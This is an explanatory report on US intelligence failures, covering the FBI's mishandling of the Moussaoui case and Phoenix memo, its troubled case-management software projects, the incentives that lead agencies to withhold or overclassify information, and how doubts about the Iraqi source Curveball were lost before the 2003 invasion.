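Headquarters left out much of the Minneapolis office's alarm about Moussaoui when it wrote to other agencies. In its request for emergency search authority (FBI, 2001), later a defence exhibit at his trial, the office told headquarters that nobody yet knew how far Moussaoui's plan had advanced or how many accomplices he had. On 4 September headquarters sent a message about the case to the CIA, the FAA and several other agencies. The message listed the steps in the investigation but not the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft, and it requested no action. Headquarters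 had also refused to let Minneapolis give the FAA a fuller report. The case agent took the message to the local FAA office himself, but the two employees he briefed said he had conveyed no urgency.

### Who knew what in late August

By late August, the International Terrorism Operations Section at FBI headquarters had the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and information that Mihdhar and Hazmi might be in the country. Hill reported that apparently nobody there connected them with one another or with that summer's warnings of an attack.

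The chief of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit was the first addressee on Williams's memo, but he had not seen it when he told the Minneapolis office that it needed a recognized foreign power. Both cases also involved a connection to Khattab, which headquarters staff discounted each time, partly because they did not treat his group as part of al-Qaeda.

The FBI lawyers who had thought the evidence on Moussaoui too weak told Hill's staff that they would have forwarded the warrant request to the Justice Department if they had known about the Phoenix memo. That was easy to say afterwards, and the memo did not mention Moussaoui, but it would have given them a reason to see him as part of a possible pattern. The 9/11 Commission similarly thought that acting on the memo would not have uncovered the plot but might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

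The CIA's leaders heard about Moussaoui before the FBI's did. The Minneapolis case agent, frustrated with headquarters, had contacted an FBI official on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. On 23 August, CIA staff told their director, George Tenet, about the case in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Levin (2002) pointed out in *CIA/FBI Failures in Regard to Two of the September 11 Hijackers* that the center alerted CIA stations worldwide on 24 August, eleven days before the FBI sent its own message.

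The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone briefed Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, or Thomas Pickard, its acting director, about the Moussaoui case before 11 September. Michael Rolince, who ran the section handling the case, had heard about Moussaoui in two passing hallway conversations. He understood only that the Minneapolis office might call to complain about headquarters. The acting head of that office did call supervisors in the section on 27 August, but declined to take the matter above them to Rolince.

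Tenet knew that Moussaoui wanted to fly a simulated 747 from London to New York and had asked about the aircraft's doors. But he regarded the matter as the FBI's case and did not discuss it with the bureau or the White House.

### What an agent could search

The FBI kept its case documents in Automated Case Support, introduced in 1995. The system stored the text of memos and tracked leads, but distributed both badly. A routing table sent each lead to an office's electronic folder according to its case number, and a clerk then assigned it to someone, who got no alert and had to remember to check the folder. Everyone else whose name was on a memo had to search the system to learn it existed. Searching was so cumbersome that employees usually did not bother, which is why most of Williams's addressees never saw his memo.

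According to Hill, many staff worked around the system by using email and double-checking that nobody was neglecting important messages. Several employees conceded that "Routine" leads might be getting lost when the offices had not also contacted each other directly about them. After the attacks, the FBI counted 68,000 outstanding and unassigned counterterrorism leads dating back to 1995, although employees had probably completed some of them without updating the system.

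FBI staff could find relevant documents in the bureau's computers, despite real limits on searching. Critics later complained that agents could search for a single word such as "flight" but not for a phrase such as "flight school". But when the Joint Inquiry was gathering evidence, FBI staff searched the computers for "flight schools", "airplanes" and "hijackings", and the inspector general reviewed what they found. The material went back to 1983, though most of it was from 1998 and 1999. In a May 1998 memo, an Oklahoma City agent recorded that the office's chief pilot had seen large numbers of Middle Eastern men training at local airports.

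The FBI also had trouble handling its most sensitive intelligence, a problem that a better search of its case files would not have solved. Agents in New York and San Diego could not work on compartmented material at their desks, and the inspector general found that one New York squad of up to 25 people shared a single secure telephone.

### Trilogy and the Virtual Case File

The FBI was trying to replace its computers before the attacks. In late 2000 Congress approved a three-year modernisation programme called Trilogy, at a planned cost of about $380 million. It consisted of new desktop computers, new networks and new software for investigators. DynCorp won the contract for the computers and networks, and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) won the software contract.

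SAIC's original job was to give agents a web page through which to use the old systems. After the attacks, the FBI decided this was not enough and asked for a new case management system, the Virtual Case File, to replace Automated Case Support. It wanted the system quickly but had not decided what the system should do. SAIC later complained of about 400 changes to the requirements. The contracts paid the companies' costs plus a fee and set no firm milestones for completion, so the FBI had little leverage when the work fell behind schedule.

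The bureau's management kept changing as well. In an audit published in February 2005, the Justice Department's inspector general counted 15 key technology managers on Trilogy since November 2001, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. He blamed the programme's troubles on poorly defined requirements, weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and a lack of continuity. The FBI also had no overall plan for how its systems should fit together.

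The National Research Council, which advises the government on science and technology, reached similar conclusions in *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004). It strongly opposed the FBI's plan to switch everyone to the new system at once, which could have left agents without a backup if the system failed. It also warned that the Virtual Case File suited criminal investigation but would not meet the needs of intelligence analysts. Even a working version might not have helped much with the kind of study Williams had requested.

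SAIC delivered the Virtual Case File in December 2003, and the FBI refused to accept it. An arbitrator examined 59 disputed problems and attributed 19 to changes in the FBI's requirements and 40 to SAIC's errors. The FBI tested a reduced version in its New Orleans office, then abandoned the project in 2005. It had spent about $170 million on the software, and its director, Robert Mueller, told Congress that roughly $105 million of that was lost. The new computers and networks arrived, but Trilogy's total cost had risen to about $581 million, and agents were still using Automated Case Support.

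### Sentinel

In March 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build another replacement, called Sentinel. This time it planned to introduce the system in four phases, finishing by the end of 2009 for $425 million. The first phase, in 2007, gave agents web-based access to the old system, much as SAIC's original contract had intended. The later phases ran into delays and complaints about quality. In 2010 the FBI stopped the remaining work and took over development itself, with a smaller team that built and tested the software in short cycles.

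Sentinel became available to all FBI employees on 1 July 2012, almost eleven years after the attacks. It let them write, approve and search case documents electronically.

The Justice Department's inspector general surveyed users of Sentinel, the FBI's case management system, for an audit published in September 2014. Most thought it had improved their work and made it easier to share information. Searching was still a weakness, and only 42 percent of those who used the search function said they often got the results they needed. Some got more results than they could read, while others got none for documents they knew existed. By then the budget had risen to about $550 million, including the cost of running the system after its launch.

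### How much of the failure was technical?

The FBI's computers contributed to the Phoenix memo being overlooked. A simple alert to everyone named on it would have brought it to the attention of both unit chiefs. The chief of the Radical Fundamentalist Unit told the inspector general that he would have sent it on to Rolince for a decision. He may have, but he was already reviewing 30 to 45 such communications a day and relied on his analysts to tell him which ones mattered.

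Better searching would also have shown the analysts, who worried that Williams's proposals might amount to racial profiling, that headquarters had already tried something similar. In 1999, after a report that another terrorist group planned to send students to America for aviation training, headquarters asked 24 field offices to look for such students and arranged to request student records from the immigration service. The field offices did little, the immigration service supplied nothing, and in November 2000 headquarters told its offices that further investigation was "imprudent". This history might have encouraged the analysts to take up Williams's ideas, but it could just as easily have persuaded them to drop the matter.

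In August 2001 an agent in Oklahoma visited a flight school where Moussaoui had trained. He had also gone there in 1999, to ask about a man the FBI had identified as Bin Ladin's personal pilot. He told Hill's staff that he should have connected the two visits. A search for the school's name might have turned up the 1999 lead, if someone had filed it under that name.

These examples depend on someone having the time and a reason to search. The Bin Ladin unit's analyst had the memo, a list of questions and access to the files, but she did not begin searching. The New York agent read the memo and rejected it. A search engine could have shown either of them more documents, but they or their supervisors would still have had to decide that flight training deserved attention that summer.

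Technology explains much less of the Moussaoui case. Minneapolis and headquarters were in regular contact by telephone and email, and argued over facts both already had. The supervisor needed accurate legal advice about foreign powers, and the lawyers needed to speak to the agents. Someone in Minneapolis or the section also needed to tell Rolince plainly that the field office suspected a hijacking.

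The best evidence about Moussaoui would have come from a prisoner, Ahmed Ressam, rather than from the FBI's files. Ressam had tried to bomb Los Angeles airport at the turn of the millennium, and by 2001 he was in American custody and cooperating with investigators. Nobody asked him about Moussaoui in August. After the attacks he recognised Moussaoui from the training camps in Afghanistan, and the 9/11 Commission believed that this identification would have ended the dispute over the warrant if he had made it in August.

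## Why do agencies withhold information that others need?

In June 2001, an FBI analyst kept NSA reports about Mihdhar from the *Cole* investigators, though most of the failures before the attacks involved no such refusal. The 9/11 Commission called "the human or systemic resistance to sharing information" the biggest impediment to all-source analysis. Some of this resistance comes from formal rules that let the agency that produced a report decide who else may see it. Officials also mark documents as more secret than they need to be, and agencies compete for money and credit. Officers are sometimes right to withhold a report, however, because a leak can get an informant killed.

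### Originator control

Originator control (ORCON) is a marking that forbids recipients to pass information on without the consent of the agency that produced it. It is closely related to the broader "third agency rule". Under Clinton's 1995 secrecy order, an agency that received classified information from another department could not send it to a third without the first department's consent. Before the attacks, a directive from the Director of Central Intelligence relaxed this rule somewhat so that intelligence could reach its users in time. ORCON lets the producing agency keep tighter control over particular reports.

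The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the attacks to oversee the intelligence agencies, issued the detailed rules in *Application of Dissemination Controls* in July 2012. Under the 2012 rules, if the CIA sends the FBI an ORCON report about a suspect, the FBI may circulate it inside the bureau and to officials who directly support the attorney general. To show the report to another department, the bureau must ask the CIA, explain why the new readers need it, and list every agency that would receive it and every way they would use it.

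The CIA then has three days to review the request, and can normally extend this to about a week. If someone has to act at once, for instance to make an arrest, the CIA must answer within 24 hours. It must justify any refusal in writing, and the FBI can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. If lives are in imminent danger and the FBI needs an answer in less than eight hours, it can treat the matter as an emergency under the president's secrecy order.

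Recipients can read an ORCON report, but they need the originator's advance consent before they take any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. An FBI agent could therefore learn from a CIA report where a suspect was staying and still have to ask the CIA before going there.

Control is this strict because some reports reveal their source. If only four people attended a meeting, a host who sees an accurate account of it can infer that one of the other three is probably an informant. ODNI allows the marking when a report would expose a source or method that the target could then defeat, and the classification level and other controls would not be enough. Originators are supposed to decide case by case and leave the marking off when a milder control would do.

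Even if every originator follows these rules, ORCON shares a weakness of need-to-know, because the person asking for permission has to name the new readers in advance. An assessment that includes any ORCON material can also go only to people the originator has authorised to see that material. The analyst has to seek permission, accept a smaller readership or leave the material out, and may be tempted to leave it out when a deadline is close. The 2012 rules encourage originators to approve further readers in advance, which helps when they can guess who those readers will be.

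Some evidence suggests that agencies overused the ORCON marking. In an internal newsletter from April 2006, later published by The Intercept as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), the NSA claimed that avoiding ORCON had increased the dissemination of counterterrorism reporting by 75 percent. The NSA was describing its own success, and wider dissemination does not prove that the new readers used the reports. But if the agency could move so much reporting out of ORCON channels within months, much of it probably had not needed the marking.

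American officials have less freedom to share intelligence from abroad. A foreign service may hand over a report only on condition that the Americans mark it ORCON, which ODNI calls a "condition of passage". The partner has good reason to insist, since it cannot easily check how the Americans handle its secrets, and their carelessness could send its informant to prison. Its main protection is the threat to stop supplying intelligence. It may also restrict access to the informant, as Germany did with Curveball, an Iraqi who claimed to know about biological weapons. The Director of National Intelligence can overrule the CIA, but if he overrules a foreign government, it may stop sending reports. ODNI therefore tells American negotiators to keep ORCON conditions to a minimum in future agreements.

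### Overclassification

Overclassification means restricting information more tightly than the harm from its disclosure justifies. Under Obama's 2009 order, only officials with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. But anyone who repeats classified information in a new document must carry over its classification, so much of the daily marking falls to analysts and other staff who follow earlier decisions. Dissemination controls such as ORCON spread similarly. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on markings, requires writers to copy these controls into any new product that uses the information, unless the originator agrees otherwise. Writers are also supposed to keep controlled and uncontrolled information in separate passages, because mixing them makes the uncontrolled part harder to share.

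In practice, the 9/11 Commission wrote, "No one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information", although it considered those costs substantial even in financial terms. Formal rules do discourage excessive secrecy. Clinton's and Obama's executive orders both say that officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, and both provide for sanctions against people who classify it improperly.

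Officials who classify documents have more reason to worry about marking them too low than too high. If a document marked too low leaks, investigators can identify the official who marked it and ask for an explanation. Marking a document too high harms people in other agencies who never receive it, but they are unlikely to complain because they don't know it exists. People who have the document can challenge its marking, but they have little reason to, since they can already read it.

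Some strange-looking markings are justified, because a hostile intelligence service can piece together items that mean little on their own. The date of a trip may be harmless until someone compares it with a hotel register. Overclassification is also hard to measure, because it depends on how much harm a disclosure would have done, and experienced officials can disagree about that. But almost any fact might be combined with others, so classifiers can justify classifying everything if they accept that possibility as a reason without asking who might combine the facts and how.

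Too much secrecy can weaken the protection of real secrets. Officers who keep seeing "Secret" on trivial documents may stop taking the label seriously, and people who handle large numbers of classified papers have less time to guard the few whose disclosure could get someone killed.

### Turf

Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind* (2007), blamed the CIA's and FBI's failure to adapt to terrorism partly on the self-interest of politicians and career officials. She pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency has no reason to think about how the government runs Social Security. But national security agencies work on overlapping problems, so when one gains authority, another usually loses some. Their officials therefore tend to see reform as a zero-sum fight over turf, meaning the subjects, tasks and powers that each agency regards as its own.

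Zegart recounts in *Spying Blind* that the departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together in the 1940s to strip the proposed CIA of its power to coordinate other agencies. The FBI lobbied hard to keep the CIA out of domestic intelligence, although a widespread fear of creating an American Gestapo also contributed to that restriction.

Agencies went on resisting change after the Cold War. Zegart counted 340 recommendations on intelligence in twelve studies between 1991 and 2001. About 84 percent of them concerned the same shortcomings that official investigations later found crucial to 9/11, and the government had carried out almost none. Since the problems were already known, ignorance cannot explain the inaction. Zegart's explanation includes self-interest, the inertia of large organisations, and the many opportunities the American system gives opponents to block legislation.

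Her evidence is mostly about why agencies resist reorganisation, and an official who opposes a new bureaucracy might still be willing to send a report to a colleague at another agency. The law professor Nathan Sales addressed information sharing directly in *Share and Share Alike*, arguing that agencies see it as a threat to their influence over senior policymakers and to their freedom to pursue their own priorities. If the CIA alone has a good source on a terrorist group, the president has to ask the CIA about that group. Once three other agencies have the same reports, he can ask any of them, and the CIA may find it harder to justify leading the work or receiving more money for it.

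Competition for credit can also lead agencies to withhold information. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013) described a common interpretation of 9/11 in which the FBI and the CIA were in a tournament, each expecting that only one agency would be rewarded for stopping an attack. An agency in that position can rationally withhold a lead that would help the other win. The Becker-Posner blog (2009), written by the economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner, raised this incentive as an objection to having agencies compete and giving more resources to the more successful one.

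Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, applied the economics of organisations to both 9/11 and the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. They treated turf wars as a form of what economists call influence activities, or efforts to sway whoever hands out money, jobs and authority. An agency does this when it withholds its best material from other agencies so that it can present it to the White House itself. This may well improve the agency's position but does little to find terrorists.

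An experiment suggests that larger rewards would not necessarily lead agencies to share more. *Turf Wars* (2014) describes a game in which one player controls a project and decides whether to let others work on it. Letting others in can produce more, but it also creates competitors, because the reward depends on how well each player does compared with the rest. In the model, raising the reward could make collaboration more or less likely, depending on the starting point, and the laboratory results confirmed the main predictions. Players in a laboratory do not have careers to protect or an attack to prevent, so the experiment shows only that this effect is possible. Still, a government that simply increased the reward for catching terrorists could end up with less sharing.

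It is harder to show that turf was the reason in a particular case. After Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the FBI apparently decided to seek criminal charges without first consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the Department of Homeland Security. Sales suggested that the FBI may have feared losing control of the investigation. That is plausible, but an agency that spends most of its time building criminal cases would probably seek charges anyway.

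Rivalry over turf doesn't explain much of what happened to the CIA's cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, since there is no good evidence that the people who read them kept quiet to save the credit for the CIA. In August 2001, Tenet left the Moussaoui case to the FBI, and respecting the FBI's turf seems to have done more damage than any attempt to intrude on it.

### What an officer gains and loses by sharing

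According to the 9/11 Commission, officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much information, could expect few rewards for sharing it well and faced no punishment for withholding it. Some officials did have a duty to share, for instance by reporting suspected terrorists for the watchlist, but a duty has little effect on behaviour if there are no consequences for neglecting it.

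A hypothetical example shows how a sensible officer could withhold a report that he should share with another agency, which might be able to use it. If he shares it, there is a 1 percent chance of a leak, which would do 100 units of harm to him (through lost promotions or legal trouble, say) and 200 to the public. There is also a 0.1 percent chance that the report helps stop an attack, in which case he gets credit worth 50 units and the public gains 10,000. If he withholds it, nothing changes for him.

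| | Officer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a leak | 1% × 100 = 1 | 1% × 200 = 2 |
| Expected benefit of sharing | 0.1% × 50 = 0.05 | 0.1% × 10,000 = 10 |
| Net result of sharing | −0.95 | +8 |

So he withholds the report, although the public would be better off if he shared it. He does not have to be lazy or disloyal to do this. A leak would harm him half as much as it would harm the public, but a success would benefit him only one two-hundredth as much as it would benefit the public. If he shared a thousand such reports, he could expect ten leaks and one success.

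Any of three changes would reverse his choice, though some are unrealistic. His credit for stopping an attack could rise above 1,000, twenty times what it is now. His superiors could reduce the penalty for a leak from 100 to less than 5, but then he might become careless with reports that are dangerous to share. They could also punish him whenever he withheld a report that would have stopped an attack, but because this would happen so rarely, the penalty would have to exceed 950.

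A small but certain reward works much better. If his annual appraisal gave him credit worth 1 for each report he properly shared, he would come out 0.05 ahead. Congress did something similar for the military in 1986 when it required officers to serve outside their own service to be promoted. But the appraisal would have to judge whether he had shared each report properly. If it only counted reports, he could improve his score by sending everything to everybody, and his colleagues would have to search for the useful ones.

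The example probably exaggerates how often an officer suffers for sharing something with a cleared colleague, since investigators may never trace a leak back to him. But he acts on the risk he perceives, and a single story about a ruined career can make that risk seem large. Repealing the laws that prevent sharing would therefore not be enough. *Share and Share Alike* complained that after a decade of reform Congress had removed some legal barriers and urged agencies to cooperate, but had done little about what Sales called the "iron law of agency self-interest". The former commissioners seem to have agreed. According to OODA Loop's *Can We Hold Them Back a Grade*, they later graded the government's progress and gave it a D for changing the incentives to share.

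### When withholding is right

Suppose instead that the report would identify an informant inside a terrorist group, so that the harm to the public from a leak would be 2,000 rather than 200. The expected harm would then be 20, which is more than the expected benefit of 10, so the officer would be right to keep the report to himself, or at least to show it to far fewer people.

The Ames case showed that such losses are real. Even when nobody dies, a source can stop producing. A target who learns that his phone is tapped will stop using it, and the agency will lose all his future calls on it. Other agencies lose those calls too, so an officer who protects a source may also be protecting their supply of intelligence. Potential informants will also want to know what happened to the last one. And when a partner government stops supplying intelligence after a leak, the agency also loses reports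 that had nothing to do with the leak.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that each reader independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a report. The chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent with 100 readers and about 9.5 percent with 1,000. The benefit of sharing rarely grows as fast. The first few readers in a new agency might include someone who recognises a name, but the last few hundred probably add very little. Leaks did follow when the post-9/11 reforms widened access.

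Sharing can also fail without any leak. Sims and Gallucci (2010), in *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering*, compared it to the game of Telephone, in which players drop or garble a message as they pass it along. Another version of the article, the MacArthur Foundation's *Why Intelligence Sharing Can't Always Make Us Safer*, argued that critical information should reach the people who can act on it, but need not always go to every part of the intelligence community first. This is a good argument against sending everything everywhere, but it is less helpful in a case like Mihdhar's, where the CIA did not realise that the people who could act included the FBI and the officials who kept the watchlist.

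Agencies can often share part of a report and withhold the rest by adding a tear line. The text below the line doesn't reveal the source, so it can go to many more readers than the text above. The 9/11 Commission wanted every report to begin in its most shareable form, with further details available on request, and the 2012 ORCON rules require originators to separate the substance from the source with a tear line or a similar method. In the example, a version that hid the informant's identity might reduce the public harm from a leak from 2,000 back to 200, and sharing would again be worthwhile.

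A tear line cannot help when the information itself points to the source, as in the meeting of four people. It also removes details that readers need to judge how far to believe a report, such as whether the source was in a position to know what he claimed and whether his handlers had begun to doubt him.

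## How did doubts about the source Curveball get lost?

American analysts lacked or discounted these details when they judged an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He claimed to have helped build truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons, and his invented story became the main support for one of the American government's central charges against Iraq before the invasion of March 2003. German, British and American intelligence officers had all expressed doubts about him beforehand, but their doubts reached fewer people than his claims did.

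Two official investigations reconstructed the case. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, with many passages blacked out. The Silberman-Robb Commission, a presidential commission, followed the doubts in more detail in the *Case Study* in its March 2005 report.

### From a refugee centre to the United Nations

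Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum, according to *The Curveball Saga*, a Los Angeles Times investigation (Drogin and Goetz, 2005). He first said that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological agents. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

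Curveball spoke Arabic, English and a growing amount of German. The BND gave German summaries of his interviews to a team from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the team translated them into English. The DIA's human intelligence branch, the Defense HUMINT Service, then sent the reports to the rest of the intelligence community. The Silberman-Robb Commission counted almost 100 reports, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives 112 in one chapter and 95 in another. The most important readers were at WINPAC, the CIA centre that analysed foreign weapons programmes.

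The BND refused to let the Americans interview Curveball, saying at various times that he hated Americans and that he spoke no English. The DIA could submit questions, and in the autumn of 2002 the BND let CIA analysts do so too. On 20 December 2002, the BND again refused a meeting but agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected the source. These terms differed from originator control because they let Curveball's claims circulate while restricting access to him.

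The claims became firmer over time. In December 2000 American analysts wrote of "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. A year later the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a joint assessment by all the agencies, stated flatly that Iraq had biological weapons. Yet Curveball had stopped providing new information in September 2001, according to *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Drogin and Goetz found that analysts had calculated the maximum output of seven mobile laboratories, although Curveball claimed to have seen only one.

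On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the American case to the United Nations Security Council. He described an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile facilities and had been present both when it was producing biological agents and when an accident at the site killed twelve technicians in 1998.

BND officials later told Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had never claimed to have made biological weapons and had only heard rumours of an accident. Some of the story may well have changed in translation. But the Germans had an obvious reason to distance themselves from it, and in May 2000 they had allowed a medical test to check his claim to have been present at the accident. American records were not much clearer. In December 2003 the DIA officer responsible for the reports told the Senate committee's staff that Curveball had never claimed his project produced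 biological agents. The agency withdrew that statement a month later, and the officer said he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

### The early warnings

The official who went to the medical test was the only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war. He was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, and the Germans introduced him as a German. The test was inconclusive, but he noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a terrible hangover. He mentioned this informally to CIA colleagues, and WINPAC's analysts heard about it.

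By early 2001 the BND was complaining that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly took. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. But it also said it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, and it continued to support him officially, so readers could use the message to justify either trusting or doubting him.

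WINPAC's analysts had some good reasons for believing Curveball. His technical descriptions made sense, and UN inspectors had found Iraqi notes about mobile fermentation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had also learned that Iraq's biological programme was much larger than they had thought. Curveball's hangover and missed appointments did not prove that he was lying.

The wall, however, directly contradicted Curveball's story. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. They likewise took their failure to find the laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. With this reasoning, they could probably have explained away any photograph that contradicted him.

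### The objections before the speech

The CIA's Directorate of Operations, which ran human sources, was more sceptical. The Silberman-Robb Commission did not name the directorate's officers, but *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) identifies the two main critics as Tyler Drumheller, head of the European division, and his subordinate Margaret Henoch.

Drumheller said he had lunch with the BND's Washington representative in late September or early October 2002 and asked for access to Curveball. By his account, the German replied that Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny saying so. Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied calling Curveball a fabricator and had only warned that he was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller said he told his superiors and WINPAC, but thought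 the matter was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources.

On 19 December an assistant to Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. Henoch argued that nobody had vetted him, that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he could stay in Germany. WINPAC's analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. After a heated argument, the assistant deferred to the analyst, whom he considered the "master" of the case.

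He then wrote a summary for briefing McLaughlin, which reported that the intelligence community had found Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". It mentioned unanswered questions and a possible change of mind in the BND only after listing reasons to believe Curveball. One reason was that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that no such replication had taken place.

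Henoch said that she and Drumheller took their concerns to James Pavitt, the head of the directorate, at about the same time, and that he told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but said he would have left the decision to the analysts.

In late January 2003 Drumheller saw a draft of Powell's speech. He said he crossed out the material from Curveball and told McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and his official calendar did not list one. He said it was inconceivable that he would have allowed the information into the speech if anyone had raised reservations about it. He did remember asking WINPAC's analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances.

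Tenet called Drumheller the night before the speech to ask for a phone number. Drumheller said that he warned Tenet during the call about problems with the German reporting, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet said they did not discuss Curveball.

Drumheller's account of the meeting with McLaughlin has more support than his account of the call. Henoch and Pavitt recalled him telling them about the meeting around that time, and another officer remembered emailing Drumheller's concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides. This is good evidence that Drumheller was worried before the war, but these people heard about the meeting from him. The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, though perhaps not in full. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed those doubts to Powell.

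It also found that the criticism became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. In an email before the December meeting, Henoch suggested that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". Her division later emailed McLaughlin's assistant that the Germans could not vouch for the information. A busy reader could take both emails as ordinary caution about a source and not realise that Henoch and Drumheller wanted the CIA to stop relying on him.

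On 4 February the Defense Department employee who had met Curveball emailed his concerns to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force and asked whether the Germans even knew that Curveball was who he said he was. The deputy chief invited him to talk, but wrote that the war was "going to happen regardless" of anything Curveball had told them, and took the concerns no further. The deputy chief later told the Senate committee's staff that he had been trying to calm a friend, and that WINPAC and his own superiors had already heard these objections many times.

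| Date | Who had the doubt | What it was | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Defense Department employee | Hangover, and English the Germans had said he did not speak | WINPAC knew, but a State Department analyst did not know of the suspected drinking |
| Early 2001 | BND | "Out of control" and missing | CIA operations officers and WINPAC |
| 2001 | Two foreign services | A wall blocked the trucks' route | WINPAC analysts explained it away |
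| Undated | DIA analysts | Inconsistencies in his reports | The DIA officer handling the reports did not remember their evaluation |
| April 2002 | British intelligence | Behaviour typical of fabricators | WINPAC |
| Autumn 2002 | BND representative | Unstable and possibly a fabricator, by Drumheller's account | Disputed |
| December 2002 | Henoch | Nobody had vetted him | McLaughlin's assistant and, by her account, Pavitt |
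| 27 January 2003 | CIA station in Berlin | Nobody could verify his information | CIA headquarters |
| Late January to 4 February 2003 | Drumheller | Possibly a fabricator | McLaughlin and Tenet, who both denied hearing it |
| 4 February 2003 | Defense Department employee | Doubts about his reliability and identity | Deputy chief of the Iraq task force |

### How one man looked like several

The National Intelligence Estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball, and according to the Silberman-Robb Commission, each provided a single report on the subject.

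One of the three other sources was an asylum seeker who took back his claims in October 2003. Another was a former Iraqi major whom an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had brought to the DIA. The DIA had warned other agencies in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. The Silberman-Robb Commission removed most of its discussion of the third source from its public report. The Senate committee received eight reports from him, but the published text does not make clear how much they added.

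A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the laboratories exist. If they exist, a source will certainly report them, and if they do not, there is a 1 in 4 chance that he will invent them. One report raises the probability that they exist to 80 percent. Reports from three unconnected sources raise it to about 98 percent. But a hundred reports from the same man leave it at about 80 percent, because someone who invented the first report can invent the rest. If the analyst then hears a warning about his character and raises the estimated chance of invention to 3 in 4, the probability falls to 57 percent.

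Later reports from the same source can add evidence if others can check their details. Imagery analysts found the sites that Curveball described, and WINPAC counted this as corroboration, although the images showed no mobile laboratories. Henoch pointed out that a correct description of a building proved only that Curveball had been there. Repetition could also mislead senior readers. The Silberman-Robb Commission observed that frequent items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source.

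The German and American governments also reassured each other. BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that the Americans had repeatedly assured them that three or four sources supported Curveball's story. McLaughlin's assistant cited the judgment of allied services as a reason to believe Curveball. After the invasion, American forces found two suspicious trailers, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those in the laboratories he had described. The CIA then presented the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

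Even the word "credible" added to the confusion. In the estimate it apparently meant that Curveball's reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it to mean that he was reliable.

### Why more readers would not have been enough

Curveball's claims had reached analysts throughout the intelligence community, but many of the doubts about him had not. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from many analysts who needed it. A State Department analyst told the committee's staff that without Curveball one could honestly say little more than that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts for one. The analyst might have objected to the estimate if he had known everything WINPAC knew.

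The operations officers needed to know how much depended on Curveball. Drumheller said he learned only shortly before the speech that Curveball was the main source on biological weapons. Pavitt did not recall knowing in December how central Curveball was. Officers who knew about the doubts would have had more reason to press them if they had known this.

WINPAC's analysts knew how much depended on Curveball and most of the reasons to distrust him, but they still believed him. Nobody was clearly responsible for testing him. The Defense HUMINT Service considered itself a "conduit" and expected analysts to decide whether a source was good. Analysts could judge whether his story was plausible, but they could not investigate his past or motives as operations officers might have done. Managers in the Directorate of Operations, who were supposed to know about sources, deferred to the analysts. In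 the search for Mihdhar, too, many people handled part of the case but nobody was responsible for all of it.

The former major's reports are the best evidence that circulating a warning is not enough. The DIA told other agencies that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report on mobile laboratories or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that a report was his. By July 2002 they were using his information again, and it ended up in the estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the warning attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realise that it used this source.

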